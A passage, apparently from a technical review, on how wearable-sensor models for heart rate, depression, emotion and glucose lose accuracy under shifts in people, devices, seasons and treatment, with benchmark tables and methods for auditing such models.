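Hospital charts contain what staff chose to measure, while watches and phones record people all day, including when they are cold or running and when the device is lying on a table. Researchers have built several datasets to capture this variation, and most models that looked accurate on earlier recordings did worse on them.

### The mountain trip and two older datasets

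Meier and colleagues recorded 16 healthy adults aged 22 to 69 on a trip to the Jungfraujoch. Each volunteer wore light sensors on the forehead, chest, wrist and ankle, with an ECG at the chest as the reference. The recordings last about 13.5 hours per person, or 216 hours in total.

Meier and colleagues compared the wrist recordings with two older wrist datasets. SPC12 contains five-minute laboratory recordings from 12 people. *Physically-Constrained Harmonic Separation for Robust Heart and Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) describes DaLiA as about 36 hours of recordings from 15 people doing eight everyday activities, including cycling, driving and climbing stairs. On each dataset, Meier and colleagues trained a neural network of the same design on all but one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person. They also trained the network on two datasets and tested it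 on the third. The last four rows of the table are peak detectors, which find each pulse by a fixed rule and so need no training. The figures are MAEs in beats per minute.

| Method | DaLiA | SPC12 | WildPPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on other people in the same dataset | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Network trained on the other two datasets | 17.2 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| HeartPy | 12.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
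| MSPTD | 17.2 | 20.4 | 13.3 |
| PWD | 28.3 | 21.2 | 11.7 |
| qppgfast | 13.3 | 18.0 | 19.3 |

The correlation between the network's estimates and the true heart rate was 0.86 on DaLiA, 0.85 on SPC12 and 0.42 on WildPPG. The WildPPG network was trained on data from the same mountain trip it was tested on, so a shift from laboratory to mountain can't explain its higher error. This means that the wrist signals from that day were harder to read.

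The ranking of the peak detectors also changed. PWD, which looks for the points where the signal stops rising or falling, was the worst of the four on both older datasets and the best on WildPPG. HeartPy, the best on DaLiA, had an error 58 percent larger than PWD's on WildPPG. Shao and colleagues later ran a fifth detector, NeuroKit, on WildPPG and got an MAE of 9.8, slightly better than the 10.1 of a transformer that Meier and colleagues had trained on the data.

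The second row shows the effect of the shift. Training on other datasets roughly doubled the network's error on SPC12 and WildPPG and nearly quadrupled it on DaLiA. On DaLiA and WildPPG, the best peak detector beat the transferred network. Meier and colleagues had applied the same filter and sampling rate to all the recordings, so the higher error must come from something else, such as the sensors, the activities or the range of heart rates.

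A network tested on WildPPG had trained almost entirely on DaLiA's 15 people, because the other training dataset, SPC12, lasts only about an hour. A few of the published figures must be misprints, because two other networks have a mean absolute error on DaLiA that is larger than their root-mean-square error, which is impossible. The main pattern is too large for a few misprints to explain.

Recordings from daily life may still be good training material. *Pulse-PPG* (2025), which describes a foundation model for pulse signals, reports that pretraining on them gave better results in 10 of 11 comparisons, including some on laboratory and clinical data.

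### Temperature and the range of heart rates

Cold weakens the pulse signal, so Meier and colleagues added the temperature inside the sensor's case as an input to another version of the network. This lowered its MAE on WildPPG from 8.62 to 8.37, and adding the arm's movement as well lowered it to 8.13. Both gains are small next to the gap in MAE of about 4 beats per minute between DaLiA and WildPPG. Temperature can indicate that a window may be unreliable, but it can't restore a pulse that the sensor barely detected.

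The fall in correlation probably overstates how much worse the estimates became. Correlation depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the size of the errors, and more than seven hours of the trip were rides in a van, a cable car or a train. Meier and colleagues don't report the spread of heart rates, but their scores give a rough upper limit for its standard deviation σ:

σ ≤ RMSE / √(1 − r²)

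For DaLiA, a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 10.0 and a correlation (r) of 0.86 limit the spread of heart rates to about 20 beats per minute. For WildPPG, an RMSE of 15.0 and r = 0.42 limit it to about 17. If these limits are the actual spreads, the correlation for WildPPG would have been 0.64 had heart rates on the mountain varied as much as in DaLiA and the errors stayed the same. On this estimate, larger errors explain about half of the fall from 0.86 to 0.42, and a narrower range of heart rates explains the other half.

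The same limit gives an upper bound on the RMSE of the missing constant baseline, which always predicts the average heart rate. That RMSE equals σ, so it is at most about 17 on WildPPG, and the network's 15.0 was at best about a tenth lower. These figures are approximate because the published scores may be averages over people whose heart rates vary by different amounts.

The best result on WildPPG has improved since 2024. *Cross-Site Transformers Are Robust Heart Rate Estimators* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) combined the wrist and chest signals and reached an MAE of 6.52. With only the wrist signal, and a noisy copy of it in place of the chest signal, the MAE was 9.46, worse than the 2024 network with temperature. With only the chest signal, it was 7.68.

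They also ran a smaller version of the model and replaced the information its wrist half took from the chest with information from an unrelated window. This roughly doubled the error, while replacing the information the chest half took from the wrist raised it by about a third. The improvement therefore depends mainly on the chest sensor, and someone who wears only a watch wouldn't get it.

Both sets of results come from the same 16 people. All of them had light skin, types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, so WildPPG can't show whether cold or movement affects darker skin more. With so few people, one or two unusual wearers can also change the average noticeably.

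### Ear, finger, wrist and neck

Shao and colleagues built an earring, a ring, a watch and a necklace around the same light sensor. Twenty people wore all four for two to six days during their usual daytime routines, with a chest strap as the reference. The participants' average age was 28, and nineteen were women, partly because the earring needs a pierced ear.

The best method for each device had an MAE of 2.3 beats per minute for the earring, 5.1 for the ring, 8.4 for the watch and 8.7 for the necklace. Shao and colleagues also trained the network design from the first row of the table above. Its MAE for the watch was 8.7, compared with 8.6 at the wrist on the mountain. These errors were similar even though the people, devices and activities were all different, so an error of 8 or 9 beats per minute seems typical for a wrist sensor in daily life with methods of this kind.

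The choice of method mattered much less at the ear than at the wrist. At the ear, NeuroKit scored best, just ahead of the best neural network, and the weakest of six detectors had an error of only 3.4. At the wrist, the same detectors had errors of 12 to 19, and the neural networks did clearly better.

Sensor position or movement could explain the gap between devices. Shao and colleagues measured movement with an accelerometer in each device and calculated the error separately for the windows with the least movement. The table gives the MAE of one network.

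| Device | All windows | Calmest windows | Share of windows in the calmest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earring | 2.3 | 2.4 | over 91% |
| Ring | 5.1 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Watch | 8.5 | 6.8 | 71% |
| Necklace | 8.7 | 8.4 | over 91% |

The earring's error is slightly higher in the calm windows than overall, so the two columns probably use different averages, and differences of a tenth or two mean little. The gap in error between the watch and the earring was 6.2 beats overall and 4.4 in the calmest windows, so about 70 percent of it remained without much movement. For the ring, half remained. The necklace moved as little as the earring but had more than three times the error, so movement can't be the main reason for its error.

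Differences between people can't explain the order of the errors either. In the 191 hours when all four devices were recording the same people at the same time, the errors were 1.7, 4.2, 6.9 and 7.6. Position seems to matter more than movement, at least for the watch and the necklace.

Sensor position affects both blood supply and skin contact, though. The earlobe and finger have a strong blood supply close to the surface, and the earring is fixed in place, while the necklace hangs loosely from a chain. Shao and colleagues attribute the necklace's error to unstable contact with the skin. Contact may be only part of the reason, because the sensor that Meier and colleagues strapped to the chest had an MAE of 8.6, almost the same as their wrist sensor. To separate the effects of contact and blood supply, researchers could strap the necklace's sensor firmly to the same spot and repeat the test.

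Adding movement data from one axis of the accelerometer lowered the watch's error by only about 0.3 beats and slightly raised the necklace's error. The networks for both devices also tended to give values near the middle of the range, so they are probably least accurate when heart rate is unusually high, as during hard exercise.

The participants reported skin types from 1 to 5, and the errors showed no clear pattern by skin type. Twenty people are too few to rule out an effect, especially since some moved much more than others.

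### Depression estimates from phones and wristbands

Heart rate means the same thing on a mountain as in a laboratory, but behaviour is less consistently linked to mood. A student who stays at home all week may be depressed, studying for exams or living through a lockdown.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains data from 497 undergraduates at one US university, collected over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, for a total of 705 person-years. A phone app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. Students also answered short questionnaires about once a week.

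The models used the previous four weeks of data to predict whether a student's answers showed at least mild symptoms. Between 40 and 47 percent did, depending on the questionnaire. The reference is therefore the student's own report, not a doctor's diagnosis. The weekly questionnaire also asks about anxiety.

Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms. Nine came from earlier work on depression, and the other nine were deep-learning methods, most of them designed to work on new datasets. In the easiest test, a model trained on the first 80 percent of each person's data from one year and predicted the rest. In the other tests, it made predictions for a year left out of training, moved between the years before and after the start of the pandemic, or made predictions for the same people in a different year. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the algorithms; guessing would give 50 percent.

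| Algorithm | Same year, later weeks | Left-out year | Before and after the pandemic began | Same people, other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about combinations of behaviors | 69.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| One model per sensor, then combined | 64.9% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Location and screen use only | 55.7% | 53.6% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 54.7% | 52.5% | 57.3% |

Reorder, a method from the same research group, shuffles the order of the data and trains the network both to restore that order and to detect symptoms. Its score of 57.3 percent is the best of any algorithm in any test on a different year. A model at that level might find 57 of 100 students with symptoms and wrongly flag 43 of 100 without them. *PULSE* (2026) likewise describes many of the results across years as near chance.

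The algorithm that did best within a year was no better than guessing on a left-out year. Its within-year score of 69.1 percent may also overstate how well behavior reveals mood. Students answered one questionnaire a week and each prediction used four weeks of data, so a student's first test window shares about three weeks of data with their last training window. The model was also trained on each student's earlier answers, and people who report symptoms one week often report them the next.

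A person is easy to recognize from these data. A small model trained on 50 days from each person matched a new day to the right one of 705 person-years 46 percent of the time, compared with about 1 in 700 for guessing. Xu and colleagues compared the algorithms only with a baseline that always gives the more common answer. Repeating each student's usual earlier answer would be a stricter baseline, much like using an old cuff reading to predict blood pressure.

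A model trained on data from 100 students could also identify which year a new student's day came from 91 percent of the time. Daily steps fell by nearly half when the pandemic began. In 2021, students traveled about as far each day as before the pandemic, but they still walked much less. A rule that treats few steps as a sign of depression would therefore flag far more students in 2020, whether or not more of them were depressed.

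Some links between behaviour and symptoms lasted through all four years. Students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night tended to report more symptoms. These links were among the strongest, with correlations above 0.1, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation. The poor results on new years may therefore be due partly to a weak signal and partly to links that changed between years. The tests can't separate these two causes because none of them holds out people within a single year. Some students in a left-out year had also taken part in the training years, which should have made that test easier.

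Prediction would probably be even harder in a more varied population. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study by Müller and colleagues in which predicting depression from GPS data worked much less well in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller group of students.

### The same workers in winter and early summer

The GLOBEM results for returning students suggest that a model can fail on a person whose earlier data it was trained on. In *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues (2025) looked for changes within the same people over time. They measured 24 office workers from November 2023 to February 2024 and again from April to July 2024. A wristband recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. When a worker had sat still for 50 seconds, a smartwatch prompted them to report how they felt. The researchers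 sorted the answers into high arousal (activated) and low arousal (calm).

Six of the 24 workers had enough answers of both kinds in both periods for the main analysis. The researchers trained personal models for each of the six on 90 answers from one period and tested the models on other answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | First period | 77.1% | 0.586 |
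| First period | Second period | 71.6% | 0.548 |
| Second period | Second period | 73.1% | 0.568 |
| Both periods | Second period | 73.4% | 0.571 |

Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in the second period. Even a model trained on that period reached only 73.1 percent, so 4.0 of those points were lost because the period was harder to predict. The other 1.5 points were lost by using an old model. By AUROC, the two causes contributed about equally. Sakimura and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to a changed link between body signals and arousal.

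All the AUROCs are close to 0.5, so even the fresh models learned little. The accuracies look better only because most answers were calm. The small reported standard errors come from resampling the same six workers' answers, so they don't account for differences between workers.

The shapes of the learned relationships are more informative than the scores. For each signal, the researchers plotted how the model's estimate of arousal changed with the signal's value and compared the curves for the two periods. Heart rate had the most stable curves, although one worker's changed considerably. The lowest skin conductance in each window was the least stable signal. For two workers, it had almost no effect on the estimate in the first period and a strong positive effect in the second.

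Sweat raises skin conductance, and people sweat more in warm weather, so the season may explain part of this change. If so, the room's temperature and humidity acted like the unrecorded variable in the blood-pressure example, and the same reading corresponded to a different state in June than in December. The study covered only one winter and one early summer, so it can't distinguish a seasonal change, which would reverse by the next winter, from a lasting one. A developer would need to update the model if the change is lasting, but could keep last winter's data if it is seasonal.

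Sakimura and colleagues suggest updating such models about every five months, a figure that reflects the timing of their two measurement periods and not a measured rate of drift. They also recommend monitoring a model's accuracy and retraining the model when accuracy falls, which requires the wearer to keep answering questions about how they feel.

### A much larger open dataset

Most of these datasets are small, and larger ones have usually belonged to companies. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) released recordings from 11,894 people who used My Heart Counts, a Stanford University research app. The data include more than 67 million hours of steps, heart rate, sleep and workouts, recorded by the minute on iPhones and Apple Watches. The benchmark has 32 prediction tasks, including diabetes, blood pressure and mood, and splits the data by person.

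The best model on these tasks was LSM-2, the researchers' version of a Google foundation model. Its error was 16.5 percent lower on average than that of a simple linear model. Boosted decision trees with 495 handmade features came second, at 12.3 percent lower. For medical conditions, however, no model beat the linear one, which used simple averages of the recordings plus age, sex and body mass index. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that more complex models of watch and phone data detect these conditions better.

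Large datasets still have the problems of recording in daily life. Half of the participants contributed less than about a week of data, although 13 percent contributed at least a year. Apple's software doesn't record whether a person was inactive or had left the device at home, so the researchers had to guess from the pattern of the data. Another foundation model needed weeks in which people wore the device enough, but 63 percent of its test cases had no such weeks, so the researchers used the linear model's output for those cases.

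About 77 percent of participants were male, and 82 percent of those who gave their ethnicity were white. Participants reported most of the medical conditions themselves, without the date of diagnosis, so a model may be detecting the effects of an illness or its treatment rather than predicting the illness.

The recordings also come from 92 models of phone and watch over more than a decade, and older devices may be more common among people with certain incomes, ages or illnesses. A model could then learn to recognize the device instead of the condition. The person-wise split wouldn't reveal this because the same device models appear in both the training and test sets. Schuetz and colleagues say they didn't test for such shortcuts, and they leave transfer between devices to future work. The data would allow researchers to train on recordings from older watches and test on newer ones, or to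 train on the first years and test on the last.

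## Glucose models across patients, meals and treatment

In people with type 1 diabetes, daily routine changes the glucose level a model tries to predict. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Suppose two people have both had a steady glucose of 150 mg/dL for half an hour. One took insulin for a meal and then skipped the meal, and the other has just eaten without taking any insulin. An hour later the first may be at 90 and the second at 220, although their glucose traces were identical when the model made its forecast.

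Exercise and the treatment device also affect glucose. Many people wear a pump that delivers a slow background supply of insulin (basal insulin) and larger single doses for meals or high readings (boluses). Newer pumps adjust the insulin automatically from a glucose sensor's readings. Pumps with different control algorithms may respond differently to the same reading, so a person's later glucose depends partly on which pump they wear. Clinicians usually consider glucose low below 70 mg/dL and high above 180 mg/dL. A severe low can cause confusion, seizures or coma.

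Besides forecasting glucose from a sensor's past readings, researchers have tried estimating current glucose from wristband signals, without a glucose sensor.

### Guessing glucose from a wristband

*Systematic Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Cross-Subject Glucose Prediction* (Beten, Lococco and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 16 people whose long-term average glucose was normal or slightly raised. For 8 to 10 days, each wore a glucose sensor and a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The researchers excluded one person who had too few usable recordings. They trained a separate model on each of ten people and tested all ten models on the other five.

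For the five test people, the models' average root-mean-square error (RMSE) was between 22.7 and 30.0 mg/dL. The normalised error is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of that person's true glucose values, so always predicting the person's mean gives a normalised error of 1. The models averaged 1.17 for the person they predicted best and 1.51 for the person they predicted worst, so on average they did worse than predicting the mean. For the person with the largest RMSE, 30.0 mg/dL, predicting the mean would have given an RMSE of about 24 mg/dL.

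The models' average relative error of 16 to 18 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because glucose in people without diabetes stays in a fairly narrow range. Almost any plausible guess would be within 20 percent of the measured value much of the time.

Finding a person's mean glucose requires measuring it, but a few finger pricks would give a rough estimate, much as a few cuff readings do for blood pressure.

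Beten and colleagues also found that a model's error rose with the distance between the glucose distributions of its training person and its test person, with a correlation of about 0.6. They compared only the glucose values, so they could detect label shift but not a change in the wrist signals or in the link between signal and glucose. The correlation is also weak evidence that the models had learned anything. Suppose a model ignores the wristband and always gives the mean glucose of the person it was trained on. Its squared error on someone else is

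(standard deviation of the new person's glucose)² + (difference between the two people's means)²

This grows as the distributions move apart, just as Beten and colleagues observed. A difference in means of 15 mg/dL would produce the score of 1.17, and a difference of 18 mg/dL the score of 1.51.

The researchers don't report how each model scored on later days from the person it was trained on, so their results can't separate a failure of transfer from a lack of information in the signals. They also didn't train one model on all ten people together, which would have been a fairer test of what a manufacturer could achieve.

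### New patients in a merged dataset

Forecasting from a glucose sensor is easier because the model always has the latest reading, which in effect recalibrates it to the wearer every few minutes. The simplest forecast repeats that reading, and a model has to do better than this to be useful.

Until recently, most of the evidence came from small groups. Nearly half of the deep-learning studies in one review used a dataset of 12 people, according to *MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). GlucoBench, a 2024 benchmark, standardized tests on data from 461 people in five datasets, but it covered only glucose readings, not insulin or meals. *MetaboNet* merges datasets that record both glucose and insulin, and its public part contains 13 datasets with 1,895 people.

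In *MetaboNet-Bench*, Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used the public part to compare forecasting models. They set aside about a tenth of the people in each dataset as new patients. For a tenth of the remaining people, they trained on the first half of the recording and tested on the second. The table gives the RMSE in mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead.

| Method | Known patients | New patients |
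|---|---|---|
| GluForecast, the researchers' own transformer | 19.70 | 20.06 |
| Boosted decision trees | 20.59 | 20.95 |
| Repeating the latest reading | 25.94 | 26.42 |
| Extending the trend of the last 15 minutes | 29.92 | 30.89 |

GluForecast's error was 1.8 percent higher on new patients, but so was the error from repeating the latest reading, which involves no training. The new patients were a little harder to forecast, and training on a person's earlier data gave the model no measurable advantage. By contrast, the EEG diagnosis and blood-pressure models lost much of their accuracy on people who weren't in their training data. A glucose forecaster receives up to 15 hours of the new person's own readings before every forecast, so it has less need for training data from that person.

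Jeffries and colleagues tested forecasting on new patients but not in new settings. Every new patient came from a study whose other participants were in the training data, and usually used the same kind of sensor as those participants and often the same kind of pump. Because the researchers didn't hold out a whole dataset, they can't show how well a forecaster transfers to another pump's control algorithm.

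Adding meal and insulin records to glucose readings reduced GluForecast's error by only about 3 percent, from 20.66 to 19.95 mg/dL. Carbohydrate records alone lowered it to 20.30, and insulin records alone to 20.06. A simple linear model gained almost nothing. The gains were larger in the half hour after a meal or a correction dose, but most windows fall outside those periods, so the average understates them. The quality of the records also matters, because pumps log insulin every five minutes, while people enter their meals a few times a day at best.

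### What merging the datasets hides

The merged dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Four of the 13 datasets, with 657 people, have no usable carbohydrate records, so Jeffries and colleagues left them out. They also excluded people who inject their insulin, because long-acting injections work for longer than the 15 hours of history the models receive. This left about 1,200 people, of whom 845 came from one study of Loop, an open-source system that controls an insulin pump. A model's average score on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects how well it performs on Loop users.

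A shared file format also hides differences in the measurements. The participants wore several generations and brands of glucose sensor. One dataset has a reading every 15 minutes instead of every five, and another had its gaps filled already, so its recordings look complete. Wolff and colleagues warn that a zero in the insulin or carbohydrate column may mean that the person took none or that nobody recorded it. In the benchmark, the researchers filled up to 12 hours after a carbohydrate entry with zeros. An unrecorded lunch then looks like no lunch, and the glucose rise that follows seems to have no cause.

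Filling gaps in the glucose readings can also leak future information into a forecast. Suppose a sensor reads 120 mg/dL at noon and 90 at 12:15. A straight line between them gives 110 at 12:05 and 100 at 12:10, so a forecast made at 12:10 would use a fall that the sensor did not record until 12:15. Jeffries and colleagues filled gaps of up to 30 minutes in this way. Most participants had readings every five minutes, so the effect on the overall scores is probably small, but it could make the results for some of the smaller datasets look better than they should.

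The merged collection does allow comparisons that smaller ones couldn't support. All of the models were much less accurate for people under 20. For forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead, extending the recent trend had the largest error of any method overall, but the smallest when the true value turned out to be very low. Part of this advantage comes from testing only on windows where glucose did fall, which favors a method that often forecasts steep falls. Such a method will also raise more false alarms, so researchers have to count missed lows and false alarms together to judge a warning system.

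### Low-glucose alarms in four trials

In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) used data from four clinical trials of automatic insulin pumps. Participants in three of the trials (DCLP3, DCLP5 and PEDAP) used a control algorithm called Control-IQ. Those in the fourth, IOBP2, used a pump called iLet, which gives frequent small boluses automatically. The researchers trained separate models for each trial and tested them on patients left out of training: 24 in DCLP3, 20 in DCLP5, 21 in PEDAP and 67 in IOBP2.

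A low-glucose episode began when three readings in a row, five minutes apart, were below 70 mg/dL. The model raised an alarm if any of its forecasts for the next hour fell below a cutoff, which could differ from 70, and then raised no more alarms for at least an hour. For each model and trial, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave about two false alarms per patient per day on a separate group of patients, and kept it fixed for the test.

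The table shows the percentage of episodes that one recurrent neural network, a GRU, caught with at least the stated warning time.

| Trial | Ages | False alarms per day | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 2.8 | 96.7 | 88.6 | 75.1 | 48.3 |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 2.2 | 91.4 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 2.2 | 76.9 | 55.1 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
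| PEDAP | 2–5 | 2.0 | 74.2 | 49.5 | 31.9 | 14.5 |

The network gave 15 minutes' warning of 79 percent of episodes in IOBP2 and 55 percent in DCLP5, with almost the same number of false alarms in each. The difference was larger for ARIMAX, a classical statistical model, which gave warning of 79 percent in IOBP2 and 47 percent in DCLP5, with 2.21 and 2.25 false alarms a day. The false-alarm rates alone would not reveal these differences.

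Each model was trained on patients from the same trial, so the gap isn't a failure of transfer. Most of it comes from differences in how hard the patients are to warn in time. An alarm based only on the latest reading caught 66.5 percent of episodes in IOBP2 and 42.5 percent in DCLP5, a 24-point difference that equals about three quarters of ARIMAX's gap. Glucose also changed faster in the children, typically by about 38 mg/dL over an hour in DCLP5 and PEDAP, compared with 31 in IOBP2 and 28 in DCLP3. A fast fall leaves less time between the first visible sign and the low, which would explain why the trials differ less when 10 minutes' warning is enough. But the trials also differ in their pumps and in how they recruited people, and the evaluation doesn't separate these causes from age.

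Control-IQ can also complicate the counts by suspending the pump's insulin when it predicts a low. If this prevents the low, a correct warning counts as a false alarm, as can happen with a successful sepsis alert. The lows that remain in the data are the ones the pump failed to prevent, and these are probably harder to forecast than average.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the event is, as in Baygin and colleagues' alarm example. With the network's IOBP2 rates, about one alarm in four would be right for someone who has a low every day, and about one in 20 for someone who has one a week.

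### Why a small average error can go with missed lows

Glucose models are usually trained to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a person's glucose is 85 mg/dL and drifting down. In 30 percent of such cases it falls to 60 within the hour, and in the other 70 percent it recovers to 95. The best forecast by squared error is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 95 = 84.5. An alarm that sounds when the forecast drops below 70 would miss every one of these lows, even though the forecast has the smallest possible RMSE.

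In an earlier version of the evaluation, Namazi and Shakeri used a fixed alarm cutoff of 70 mg/dL and predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. In DCLP5, the GRU had an RMSE of 21.8 mg/dL and caught 28 percent of lows, while PatchMLP, another neural network, had an RMSE of 21.6 and caught 84 percent. Their false-alarm rates were 1.4 and 1.7 a day, respectively. The current version gives each model its own cutoff, and the two networks caught 55 and 54 percent of lows with 15 minutes' warning. Other settings also changed between the versions, but the cutoff probably caused most of the earlier difference, rather than what the networks had learned about glucose.

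Choosing the cutoff separately doesn't make RMSE a reliable guide. The next table compares the GRU with DLinear, a linear model that forecasts from past glucose alone. The RMSE is for forecasts 60 minutes ahead, and an episode counts as detected only if the model gave 15 minutes' warning. An episode counts as following a bolus if it began within 30 minutes after one.

| Trial | RMSE, GRU / DLinear | All lows caught, GRU / DLinear | Lows after a bolus caught, GRU / DLinear |
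|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 22.3 / 23.1 | 88.6% / 91.6% | 69.4% / 86.6% |
| IOBP2 | 24.1 / 26.4 | 79.3% / 85.5% | 71.1% / 81.1% |
| DCLP5 | 30.7 / 35.0 | 55.1% / 52.5% | 28.8% / 31.5% |
| PEDAP | 29.5 / 34.3 | 49.5% / 39.6% | 27.3% / 22.5% |

The GRU had the lower RMSE in all four trials, but the linear model caught more lows in DCLP3 and IOBP2, so choosing by RMSE would have led to worse warnings in those two trials.

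### Lows that follow an insulin dose

Averaged over the eight trained models and the four trials, the detection rate was 49.5 percent for episodes that followed a bolus and 67.6 percent for other episodes. Episodes that follow a bolus are important to catch because a person who takes a second dose while the first is still working may have far more active insulin than they realize.

The evidence that detection drops after a bolus is strongest in the children. In DCLP5, the GRU's detection rate after a bolus has a 95 percent interval of 20 to 40 percent, compared with 54 to 66 percent for other episodes. PEDAP has a similar gap. In DCLP3 and IOBP2 the intervals overlap, and the post-bolus interval in DCLP3 is wide, from 47 to 90 percent, because few lows there followed a bolus. The published averages imply that such lows made up only about 3 percent of episodes in DCLP3 and 6 percent in IOBP2,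 against roughly 15 percent in DCLP5 and 18 percent in PEDAP. A model's overall detection rate can therefore be excellent even if it misses many of the lows that follow a bolus.

Timing explains part of the difficulty, because the models receive only past data. If glucose goes low 10 minutes after a bolus, a 15-minute warning has to come 5 minutes before the dose, when the model has no record of it. If the low begins 25 minutes after the bolus, the model has about 10 minutes after the dose to give the same warning. The models may also have learned the effects of insulin poorly, but the trial data can't show how much this contributes, because nobody knows what each patient's glucose would have done without the dose.

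### Forecasts for a different dose

A simulator can show how the same person's glucose responds to different insulin doses when history and meals stay the same. Namazi and Shakeri used a simulator that the FDA accepts for some diabetes research, with 100 virtual adults under a simulated version of Control-IQ. They trained models on ordinary simulated days, then ran the same four hours several times for 20 virtual people left out of training, changing only the insulin. In some runs they set the basal rate between zero and four times the planned amount, and in others they added a bolus. The models received each new insulin plan and forecast the resulting glucose.

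When the basal insulin rate changed, several models forecast the wrong direction of glucose change in more than 90 percent of cases. They predicted higher glucose when insulin increased. Both linear models and neural networks made this mistake, so using a simpler design doesn't prevent it.

The likely cause is that the pump gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so extra insulin goes along with higher glucose in the training data. Suppose an unrecorded meal would raise glucose by 60 mg/dL. The pump responds with one extra unit of insulin, which lowers glucose by 40, for a net rise of 20. Without a meal, the pump adds nothing and glucose stays level. A model given only past glucose and the insulin plan learns to predict a rise of 20 when the plan includes one extra unit, and its forecasts are perfect on ordinary days.

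A person at 100 mg/dL who isn't about to eat considers taking an extra unit of insulin. The model forecasts 120, but the extra unit would actually lead to a low of 60. Tests on ordinary days couldn't reveal this error, because the pump always set doses the same way on those days. Even a model with an RMSE of zero on those tests would be unsafe for choosing a dose.

The models handled added boluses better than basal insulin, and several forecast the direction and order of the effects fairly well. But when the researchers let the models choose among 14 bolus plans, they often picked one that was riskier in the simulator than the best plan. The simulator simplifies the body, so the amount of extra risk may not carry over to patients. Reversing the effect of basal insulin is an error regardless of the simulator's details, since insulin lowers glucose in any realistic simulation.

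A model that wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose may still be adequate if it is used only for alarms and its users keep the pump from its training data. If they switch to a pump that doses insulin differently, the learned association between insulin and glucose may no longer hold, even though their bodies are the same. Researchers could test this with public data by training a model on the glucose and insulin records of Loop users and evaluating it on DCLP3 participants, who wore Control-IQ pumps. They could compare it with a model trained on other DCLP3 participants.

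## Audits that change the recording conditions on purpose

Namazi and Shakeri could tell why the forecasts went wrong because they changed only the insulin dose in the glucose simulator and kept the person, the meals and the history the same. Researchers can audit other models similarly by keeping a trained model fixed, altering one feature of the recording and measuring how the output changes.

### Readable information and used information

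A drop in a model's score on external data isn't enough to identify the cause. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a model that outlines damaged areas in brain scans and does badly at a new hospital. The scanner, the radiologists' outlines or the patients could be responsible. Cai and colleagues can separate the part of a drop due to a changed mix of signals from the part due to a changed link between signals and the true value, but all three causes could contribute to either part. A model can also keep its score for the wrong reason. If both hospitals use portable ECG machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognizes the portable machine will do well at both.

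Another approach is to look inside the model. A foundation model turns a recording into a list of numbers, and developers fit a small classifier to make a diagnosis from them. Researchers can fit a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the recording device from the same numbers. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the later steps of a model may never use information that a probe can read. Suppose the list has three numbers, the third identifies the device, the other two don't depend on it, and the diagnostic classifier gives the third a weight of zero. The probe can then predict the device every time, even though the device has no effect on any diagnosis.

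Another risk is that a powerful probe works out features that the network itself doesn't use, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes. Similarly, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) summarizes work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, compared readability with performance under new conditions. They score a probe by

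LPI = average of log₂( q(u|h) / q₀(u) )

where u is the true recording condition, h is the list of numbers, q is the probability that the probe gives to u, and q₀ is how common u was in training. If three conditions are equally common and the probe always gives 90 percent to the right one, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1.4 bits. The maximum is 1.58, and a probe that only knows how common each condition is scores zero.

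Readability and AUROC were related differently in EEGs and ECGs. In EEG recordings of brain responses to flashing letters, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal had a readability of 0.92 bits and an AUROC of 0.63 on new tasks and groups, while a network trained only on the task itself had 0.48 bits and an AUROC of 0.82. In ECGs, training to fill in hidden parts again gave the worst AUROC at new sites (0.71), but almost nothing about the site was readable (0.007 bits). MERL, an ECG foundation model, had 0.34 bits and an AUROC of 0.87. The EEG test data came from only four people, so the ranking of the EEG networks is rough, but a developer can't use one measure in place of the other.

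### Reversing the pairing of device and diagnosis

PhysioTRACE tests for use directly. The researchers fit two diagnostic classifiers to the same lists of numbers. The exposed classifier learns from data in which device and diagnosis go together. The control learns from the same data, weighted so that device and diagnosis are unrelated. Both then stay fixed while the researchers reweight the test records:

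w = π(y, u) / p(y, u)

Here y is the diagnosis, u is the device, p(y, u) is the share of test records with that combination, and π(y, u) is the share the researchers want. In an invented test set of 200 ECGs, most of the ill people were recorded on device B:

| | Device A, healthy | Device A, ill | Device B, healthy | Device B, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs in the test set | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
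| Wanted after reversal | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
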